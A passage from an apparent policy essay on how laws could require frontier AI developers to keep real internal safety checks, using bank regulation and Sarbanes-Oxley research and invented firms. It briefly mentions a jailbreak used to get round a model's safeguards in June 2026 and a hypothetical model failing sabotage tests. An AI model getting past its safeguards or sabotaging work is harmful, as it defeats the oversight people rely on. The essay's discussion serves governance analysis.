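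A safety committee at the subsidiary would be weak for the same reason as one under a controlling founder. Brackwater owns every share, so it can replace the directors at any time. A committee of the parent's board would be harder to remove if Brackwater's shares are widely held, but its members would probably know more about shipping than about AI. Google DeepMind and xAI, which also belong to larger groups, raise the same problem.

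American bank law normally puts the risk committee in the top holding company. That doesn't work for a foreign bank, whose top board is abroad. Since July 2016 the Federal Reserve has therefore required foreign banks with at least $50 billion in US assets, not counting their branches, to gather nearly all their American subsidiaries under one US holding company with its own board, risk committee and capital. Before making this rule, the Fed had seen Barclays in 2010 and Deutsche Bank in 2012 reorganise their American businesses to avoid capital requirements for bank holding companies.

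An AI law could copy this. If Lumenka sold enough in the United States, it would have to form an American company whose safety committee had to consent before it offered a model there. Brackwater would have to put all its frontier work into one company, so it could not train a model in one subsidiary and release it from another with a weaker board.

The bank rule also shows how a group can get around such a company. Credit Suisse had a US holding company when it lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 on trades with Archegos, a New York investment firm, but had booked most of the business through London. Similarly, Lumenka's American directors could refuse to sell a model in the United States but could not stop engineers elsewhere from training it or publishing its weights. For a domestic group, separation might also be expensive, because a laboratory like DeepMind shares chips, data and staff with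 the rest of the company.

A simpler rule for domestic groups would place the duty on the highest company in the group and forbid any affiliate from training or releasing a frontier model without the committee's consent. A group could not then avoid the duty by moving work between subsidiaries. Neither rule would stop the owner from replacing the committee's members, so the regulator would still need a say over who sits on it, as in the sample licence condition.

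### Reach across borders

A country can regulate a foreign company by setting conditions for selling to its people. The EU does this through the AI Act. As Kodama and Chen explain, any company that deploys a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU must meet the safety requirements unless the AI Office gives it a waiver. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the American state laws likewise apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer.

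The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, doubts that this would work for the United Kingdom. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 he rejected calls for a law on frontier AI and said that no country could pass one on its own. He feared that with such a law Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worry that the UK's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, disagrees and argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

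Byrne is right about the law, since the EU, California and New York have all legislated without waiting for anyone else. Reynolds's worry about bargaining power is also reasonable. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Most leading developers have signed the EU's code and kept selling there, but the EU's economy is about five times the size of Britain's. Access to models can also depend on US politics. CSIS notes that in June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to block non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although no foreign safety law had provoked it.

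Governance requirements are harder to confine to one country than product requirements. Tarnside could sell a more restricted model in Britain and keep the original elsewhere. It couldn't easily give a head of safety real authority over British releases only, because the training run and most of the important decisions are the same for every country. One large market could therefore change how Tarnside is run everywhere, but Tarnside would weigh the whole cost of the change against its sales in that market. Britain could probably insist on a named responsible executive or a reporting channel, but Tarnside might prefer to leave Britain rather than accept a committee that could stop its training runs.

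Reynolds also told the BBC that much of the AI race is about competition between the United States and China. A Chinese developer outside an American mandate could undo the level playing field if it were close behind Tarnside and competing for the same customers, because each delay by Tarnside's committee would give it an opening. If it were a year behind, a two-month delay would still leave Tarnside well ahead. A foreign developer may also face checks of its own, since China requires ethics committees for some AI research. Foreign competition is thus a reason to monitor the size of American developers' lead and to seek reciprocal rules, but it does not by itself make a domestic mandate pointless.

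### Federal preemption

In the United States, federal law could preempt, or override, the state laws, and SB 53 expressly yields if it does. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS.

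An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress can override one, as can an agency using power Congress has given it, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

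The more serious threat to the state laws is therefore a federal statute. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act came out of that broader effort, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). By early December, Congress had enacted neither. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though a federal standard might follow.

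A federal law could do things that no state can, such as overriding Delaware's rules on how shareholders dismiss directors. But the FRONTIER Act's provision on internal governance requires little more than California's does, and it covers a company like Fellgate less well. If Congress combined those provisions with preemption, the states could not fill the gap. Anthropic wants Congress to preempt state law only if the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and then only on the specific functions Congress takes over. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets similar conditions. This caution makes sense for governance checks, because three years without state rules would span several generations of models.

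### Should smaller developers be exempt?

Dario Amodei defends exemptions for smaller companies as a way to stop regulation from entrenching the leaders. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help their challengers. He would apply any limit on the speed of development only to the leading models, so that companies behind them could keep catching up. He cited SB 53 as an example, saying it completely exempts companies below $500 million. That is not quite accurate, because the law's lighter duties apply to a company of any size that trains a big enough model.

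An exemption meant to protect competition could reward companies without checks, because companies that are catching up are the most likely to put pressure on the leader. Suppose Tarnside's committee delays a release by two months, and Fellgate, which is exempt and has no committee, is one month behind. Fellgate would take the lead, and Tarnside's founder would have a new argument for abolishing the committee.

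Small models can also be dangerous. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill in 2024, he warned that they might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. The findings in SB 53 state that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if such companies became a serious risk, but lawmakers removed the clause. The EU's AI Office can act faster because it can designate a model below the compute threshold without new legislation.

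A fixed compute threshold will eventually cover companies far from the frontier. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Requiring every company that trains such a model to have an independent safety committee would burden many that put no pressure on Tarnside.

Revenue is a poor way to tell these companies apart. A startup that spends $3 billion a year can afford three independent directors and a head of internal audit, whatever it earns. Legislators could require the inexpensive checks, such as a reporting channel and a recorded decision by a named executive, of every developer above the compute threshold. They could require an internal power to stop a release only at companies that spend heavily or that a regulator finds to be close to the frontier. The duty should begin before a company reaches the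 frontier. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days to arrange its first audit, or until 2028 if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That may be long enough to hire an auditor, but it is a short time to build a competent board.

### How complete coverage has to be

If only close rivals put pressure on a company's checks, a mandate can leave out many developers and still work. A rival is close if it trails the company by less than roughly the longest delay the check is likely to cause. If the check could delay Tarnside by two months, Tarnside has to worry about Fellgate, which is one month behind, but not about Lumenka, which is twelve months behind. A free model from Lumenka may still take customers who don't need the best model, but it would do so whether or not Tarnside had a committee.

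The gap between developers changes, so the law's coverage must be able to change too. If Lumenka starts a year behind Tarnside and gains a month every quarter, it will be only two months behind after two and a half years. A regulator that reviewed the list of covered developers every year would have two chances to add Lumenka in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review the thresholds only once every two years, and they could raise them but never lower them. The gap could also close overnight if someone stole Tarnside's weights or Tarnside published them, and no schedule of reviews would catch that in time.

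The fourth premise is close to true for American rivals, because Congress could cover all of them by adding a spending test, counting the whole corporate group and letting a regulator designate companies that are catching up. It is weaker for foreign rivals, which a law can reach only to the extent that they need the American market. A single close rival abroad could undermine the mandate if, as in the prisoner's dilemma, being the only company without checks is very profitable, but it probably wouldn't if companies mainly want assurance that their rivals have checks too. A developer that is far behind and has no safety committee gives Tarnside no competitive reason to abandon its own. That developer could still release something dangerous, but this is a reason for rules about its models.

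## Paper compliance, cost and capture

A law could cover every close rival and still achieve little if companies comply in form only. The fifth premise of the argument for a mandate is that a law can specify checks that remain more than a formality once they are compulsory. Compulsory risk committees at banks give this premise limited support, but banks are unusual companies. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American law has also imposed governance requirements on thousands of ordinary companies, and researchers have had two decades to study the results.

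### Compliance for show

An American company that breaks the law can often reduce or avoid a penalty by showing that it had an "effective" compliance programme, with a code of conduct, training and staff to enforce them. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct. She argues that companies can easily copy the outward features of a good programme, and that a court reviewing one after an offence can't easily tell whether it was genuine. The federal sentencing guidelines stated that failing to prevent the offence did not, by itself, make a programme ineffective. That is reasonable, since no programme prevents every offence, but it means a court can't rely on the most obvious test, which is whether the programme prevented the offence.

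A company might want a useless programme because the misconduct is profitable, or because its managers collect the bonuses while its shareholders pay the fines. According to Krawiec, honest companies have to buy structures they don't need, in case an employee breaks the law anyway and a court compares them with the rest of the industry.

A law requiring AI developers to have an "effective safety committee" would invite the same behaviour. Tarnside, the invented developer, could appoint three distinguished directors who met every quarter and kept thorough minutes, while the founder decided on each release before the committee met.

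Krawiec mainly criticises the discount on liability and does not claim that all compliance programmes fail. Legislators can require a safety committee without offering that discount. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants any federal AI law to specify that compliance creates no immunity and no presumption against liability. Under such a law, Tarnside would have less to gain from a committee that only looked good, though it would still prefer a cheap one.

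Evidence also suggests that compulsory controls can be more than paperwork when an outsider checks them. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to report on the company's controls over its accounts, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. The section doesn't prescribe particular controls, and a company may keep weak ones if it discloses them.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Some of these show that companies' reports on their controls contained real information. Companies that disclosed weak controls had to correct their accounts more often, faced more enforcement and paid more to borrow. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls inadequate fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Auditors may have become more lenient, but corrections to published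 accounts also became less serious and, after an initial surge, rarer.

False accounts tend to come to light when a company runs out of cash, which gives auditors an advantage that a safety regulator would lack. A safety committee that approves everything may never be exposed, because most reckless releases will probably do no great harm. An inspector would have to look for signs of disagreement instead. She could pick five past releases, ask for every draft of their risk reports, and see what changed after the committee read them. If the committee has never changed a release date, a safeguard or the wording of a report, either Tarnside's managers are unusually good at managing risk or the committee is not working as a check.

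### What an outside director can find out

A committee may also fail because its members, though sincere, know too little. The contribution of outside directors is as hard to measure as the effect of bank risk committees, because companies usually choose their own boards.

Sarbanes-Oxley and the stock-exchange rules that followed it offered a way around this problem, because they forced some companies to add outside directors while others already had enough. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used these forced changes to estimate how outside directors affected performance. They measured how hard each company was for an outsider to understand by how many financial analysts followed the company, how far the analysts' profit forecasts missed, and how much the forecasts differed from one another.

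Companies performed better after adding outsiders to their boards if information was easy to obtain, and worse if it was hard to obtain. In an early version of the study, the two effects cancelled out on average, which may explain why many earlier researchers found that independent boards made no difference.

Frontier developers almost certainly belong in the second group. Much of their work is secret, few people outside the industry can judge it, and the evidence about a model may be only days old when the board meets. Suppose Tarnside's head of research tells the safety committee that a new model failed three of its 40 sabotage tests, but that the three tests were faulty. A director has to decide whether to trust him based only on his slides, unless she can pay an outside evaluator to rerun the tests within days.

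A law that required Tarnside to appoint outsiders to its board should also give them ways to get information, such as access to test results, a budget for experts and private meetings with the safety staff. Without these, the requirement could make the board worse.

The study measures performance by profits and market value, so a director who stopped a lucrative but dangerous release would count as a bad one. The results therefore don't prove that poorly informed directors are bad for safety. One who refused everything might even prevent a disaster, but she would probably soon lose the other directors' support. One who deferred to the head of research would add nothing.

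Expertise may matter more than complete independence. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) collected 16 studies of the audit committees that oversee companies' accounts. Ten found no benefit from having only independent members, while a few found that companies with a financial expert on the committee had more reliable accounts. Well-run companies may be more likely to appoint experts, so this is weaker evidence than the forced changes provide. It still suggests that at least one member of an AI safety committee should be able to read an evaluation report without help.

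Too many committees can also hinder oversight. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* raises the possibility that directors who spend their time on all-outsider committees have fewer chances to question managers. Tarnside's committee should be able to summon the head of research, hear his answers, and discuss them after he has left.

### Independent of managers, loyal to shareholders

An informed and independent director may still approve a dangerous release if she believes her job is to serve the shareholders. The financial crisis offers a warning, because large banks whose boards were friendlier to shareholders did significantly worse than others from July 2007 to December 2008 (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012, *The credit crisis around the globe*). These banks had been no less risky before the crisis, and they cut their lending more during it. A presentation of the study, *Why did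 some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, gives the sample as 164 banks in 31 countries, each with more than $50 billion in assets.

Poor returns in a crisis don't always mean that directors failed the public, though. *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, a study of 296 financial firms in 30 countries, also found worse share returns at firms with more independent boards, partly because these firms raised more capital from shareholders during the crisis. This was expensive for existing shareholders, but it made the firms less likely to fail, which is what a regulator would have wanted. The same study found that firms with more institutional investors had taken more risk beforehand. The two studies give little reason to think that empowering shareholders makes a company safer for everyone else.

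Armour and Gordon explain in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014) that company law encourages managers to raise the share price, on the assumption that lawsuits and regulation will make the company pay for the harm it causes. When a large bank fails, most of its victims can't sue, because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses. The bank is also bankrupt by then, unless the government has rescued it. Regulation could fill the gap, but a board devoted to the share price has a reason to lobby against it.

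Some invented figures show how this could apply to AI. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of earning Tarnside's shareholders $2 billion, and a 10% chance of costing them $5 billion and doing $100 billion of damage to everyone else, half of it to other companies. On average, the shareholders gain $1.3 billion and everyone else loses $10 billion. A director who looks only at Tarnside's value should approve the release.

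An investment fund that owned 5% of Tarnside and 5% of every other company would have an expected gain of $65 million from Tarnside and an expected loss of $250 million on its other shares. It would be better off if Tarnside held the model back. The founder, whose wealth is nearly all in Tarnside, has an expected gain of about $195 million from his 15% stake. Armour and Gordon find the same conflict at large banks, where diversified shareholders should want less risk than managers and controlling owners do. But the funds seldom intervene. Investors judge a fund manager against other fund managers, whose portfolios would lose value in the same disaster, so no fund gains much by paying to prevent it.

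Armour and Gordon think the case is weaker outside finance. The victims of a nuclear accident or an oil spill can usually sue for at least some of the harm, and governments tend to punish such companies instead of rescuing them. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the US government hinted that BP might lose its drilling licences, and by 2013 BP had recorded $42.7 billion in costs.

AI falls somewhere between oil and banking. People injured in an attack that a model made possible might be able to sue, but they would have to prove the model's part in it. If a model helped to shut down a payment network, most of the losses would be purely financial. Armour and Gordon mention faulty software as a possible source of such losses. In either case, the damage could far exceed what the developer can pay.

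Armour and Gordon propose making bank directors personally liable for negligent oversight of risk. Delaware law now largely protects directors who try in good faith to monitor the company, and their duty to monitor mostly concerns lawbreaking rather than lawful risks. The proposal would require an independent risk committee to review any strategy that could endanger the financial system. If the company then suffered a large loss, a court could examine how diligent the committee had been. Negligent directors would pay an amount linked to their earnings from the job, and insurance could not cover all of it. Following common industry practice would not be a complete defence, since the whole industry might be reckless.

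New York courts held bank directors to a negligence standard as early as 1880, so the idea has a precedent. But the two scholars say they are much surer of the problem than of their solution. It would also need changes for AI, because its lawsuits depend on a loss to the company. If Tarnside's model helped criminals shut down hospitals without harming Tarnside's own business, its shareholders would have no grounds to sue. A regulator should therefore be able to enforce the duty. The duty should also be owed directly to the public, because deaths aren't counted in the value of a diversified shareholder's portfolio.

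A statute could require safety committee members to put preventing severe harm ahead of profit, much as OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general does on safety questions. That would protect a director who voted against a release from accusations of neglecting shareholders. To make her want to vote that way, the law would also have to change who appoints her, for example by letting a body that owns no shares, like Anthropic's trust, appoint some members.

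### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost

Romano's larger complaint is that Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in a panic. The bill had stalled in the Senate until WorldCom collapsed in July 2002, a few months before an election. Legislators then adopted reforms that campaigners had wanted for years. Many had little connection to the scandals, and legislators ignored research suggesting the reforms would not work. She calls the result "quack corporate governance" and would let companies opt out by shareholder vote.

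Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, replied that the Act seemed to have improved corporate governance, but accepted that there was no definitive data yet on whether some of its provisions were worth the cost. Eight years later, Coates and Srinivasan still could not say whether the Act had done more good than harm. The costs were easier to measure than the benefits. By one estimate, section 404 cost the average Fortune 1000 company $5.9 million in the first year. Small companies paid proportionally more. Among those just large enough for section 404 to apply, audit fees rose by 86%, or about $528,000 at a company worth $135 million.

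The costs then fell, partly because companies learned and partly because the regulator relaxed its auditing standard in 2007. Investment by American companies declined, but this began in 1999 or earlier, before the Act, and also affected companies too small for section 404 to apply. That weakens the claim that the Act made companies less willing to take risks.

Auditors uncovered 24% of the frauds that came to light after the Act, up from 6% before it, and the quality of accounts improved. Coates and Srinivasan warn that the Act may not have caused these improvements. It covered nearly every large company at once, which left few others to compare them with. Companies can evidently believe that a check works but costs too much. In a survey by the securities regulator, only 19% of respondents thought section 404 had a net benefit in the years just after the 2007 changes, but in a later government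 survey, 80% of companies said that the auditor's review had improved their controls.

Money is a minor problem for frontier developers. Even the $5.9 million would be less than 0.1% of Tarnside's yearly revenue of $8 billion. Delay is the serious problem, and it can't be estimated from studies of accounting rules. Romano's opt-out would defeat the purpose of the requirement at a company like Tarnside, whose founder could win the vote alone. Her warning about haste applies much better. Congress might well pass an AI governance law in the weeks after an accident, when legislators are especially keen to be seen to act and have little time to read the bill.

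### Rules that suit the leaders

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for regulation by July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

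Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but points out that he wants the government to impose on everyone the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Governance requirements raise the same suspicion of self-interest, because a law that required every developer to have outside trustees would cost Anthropic almost nothing but force Meta and SpaceX to change how they are run.

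Amodei has defended exemptions for smaller companies and rejected the assumption that regulation always concentrates power. He compared regulators to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, and that fair institutions can limit the power of leading companies.

The exemptions address the worry about startups well, but they don't address Karpf's objection, because a rule can spare small companies and still favour Anthropic over Meta. A rule that suits Anthropic may also be a good rule, though, and legislators can judge it without settling Amodei's motives. They could ask Anthropic to support a clause that would constrain the company itself, such as one preventing its founders and employees from overruling the trust.

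Capture can also happen after the law is in force, when inspectors grow close to the companies they inspect. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an embedded evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Congress faced that problem in 2002. Until then, a part-time board dominated by the audit firms had overseen auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced it with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body with five full-time members, only two of them accountants. Compulsory fees fund the board, so neither the audit firms nor Congress, through its yearly budget, can withhold its funding. By 2014 it had more than 600 staff and a budget of about $180 million.

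Even this did not stop inspectors from moving to the firms they inspected. The audit firm KPMG hired staff from the board, and some of them helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for using this information to revise its past audit work. An AI law could make inspectors wait a year or two before joining a developer, but their pay would have to be high enough for them to accept that condition. ARI argues that the government should inspect developers at first, because no independent market for inspections exists yet, and should keep the power to step in if private inspectors later take over.

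### The restrictions of June 2026

A regulator free of industry influence may still be open to pressure from politicians. Events in June 2026 showed how much power the US government already had over frontier developers without a licensing law.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national could use its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic said the order effectively forced it to switch both models off for all customers worldwide. The government cited a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The models were still offline two weeks later, although the two sides had begun to discuss a common method for judging jailbreaks.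 The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI called the result a de facto licensing scheme.

Nothing in this record proves that the government acted for political reasons. It had a security concern, and it restrained two rival companies. But outsiders could not check why it acted. On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the commerce secretary asking what legal authority he had relied on, what technical criteria he had used and how the review worked, questions that a company suspecting a grudge would also have had.

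A power to judge who is fit to run an AI company would be even easier to abuse, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June suggests how a government might use it. According to FGS Global, the memorandum lets agency heads end contracts with AI companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policies, including companies the government considers ideologically biased. The memorandum covers only government purchases. If a licence depended on the same judgement, a company could lose its whole business over the opinions its chatbot expressed.

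This is a strong argument against a broad fitness test, but it doesn't follow that having no law is safer. The Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes. A statute with narrow grounds, written reasons and a quick appeal would have protected Anthropic better, provided it also stopped officials from using the older powers for the same purpose. Without that limit, the statute would just give officials another power.

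The appeal has to be quick because a developer gains little from winning once its model has been out of date for six months. The law also has to specify what happens while the appeal is pending. If an official objects to a sitting director, the director could keep her seat until a court rules, since a few weeks' delay does little harm. If an official believes that a model is dangerous, the pause should take effect at once but end after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it.

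Independence from the president is harder to guarantee. In 2010, the Supreme Court left the accounting board mostly intact but struck down the rule that its members could be removed only for misconduct. Members of an AI regulator might have no better protection, so the limits on what they may decide matter more than the length of their terms.

### How good the evidence is for each safeguard

Legislators who want a check to keep its substance have several features to choose from, and the support for them varies a great deal.

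| Feature | Main support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to information, staff and outside experts | Duchin and colleagues' study of forced board changes | Fairly strong that information matters, but the study measured profits, not safety |
| Outside inspection, backed by a regulator | Lower risk at closely supervised banks; the larger share of frauds that auditors found | Moderate, since inspectors failed at Davis-Besse and acted too slowly at Silicon Valley Bank |
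| An expert on the committee | Studies of audit committees that Romano collected | Modest, because good companies may choose experts |
| Protection from dismissal | The ease with which a founder can replace a board | Strong in logic, but nobody has measured whether protected directors object more |
| A duty to the public | Armour and Gordon's analysis of banks | Mostly theoretical |
| Court review | The unexplained criteria of June 2026 | Good as a protection against abuse; no evidence that it makes a committee more careful |
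| Expiry or review dates | The savings after regulators revised section 404 | Good for review, weak for automatic expiry |

Some of these features conflict. Protection from dismissal also protects a director who has stopped paying attention, which is a reason to prefer a single fixed term. Court review restrains a vindictive official, but a rich developer can also use it to wear down an honest one.

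Expiry dates are the hardest to get right. Romano recommends that emergency laws lapse unless Congress renews them, ideally after a panel of outside experts has reviewed the evidence. This would suit a field in which a compute threshold can be out of date within two years. But Congress often fails to act, and under an expiry clause the check would then end. Tarnside's founder would only have to keep his committee quiet until the expiry date and lobby against renewal. It would be better to let details such as thresholds and notice periods lapse once a regulator had new ones ready. The committee, its right to information and its members' protection would stay in force until Congress voted to remove them.
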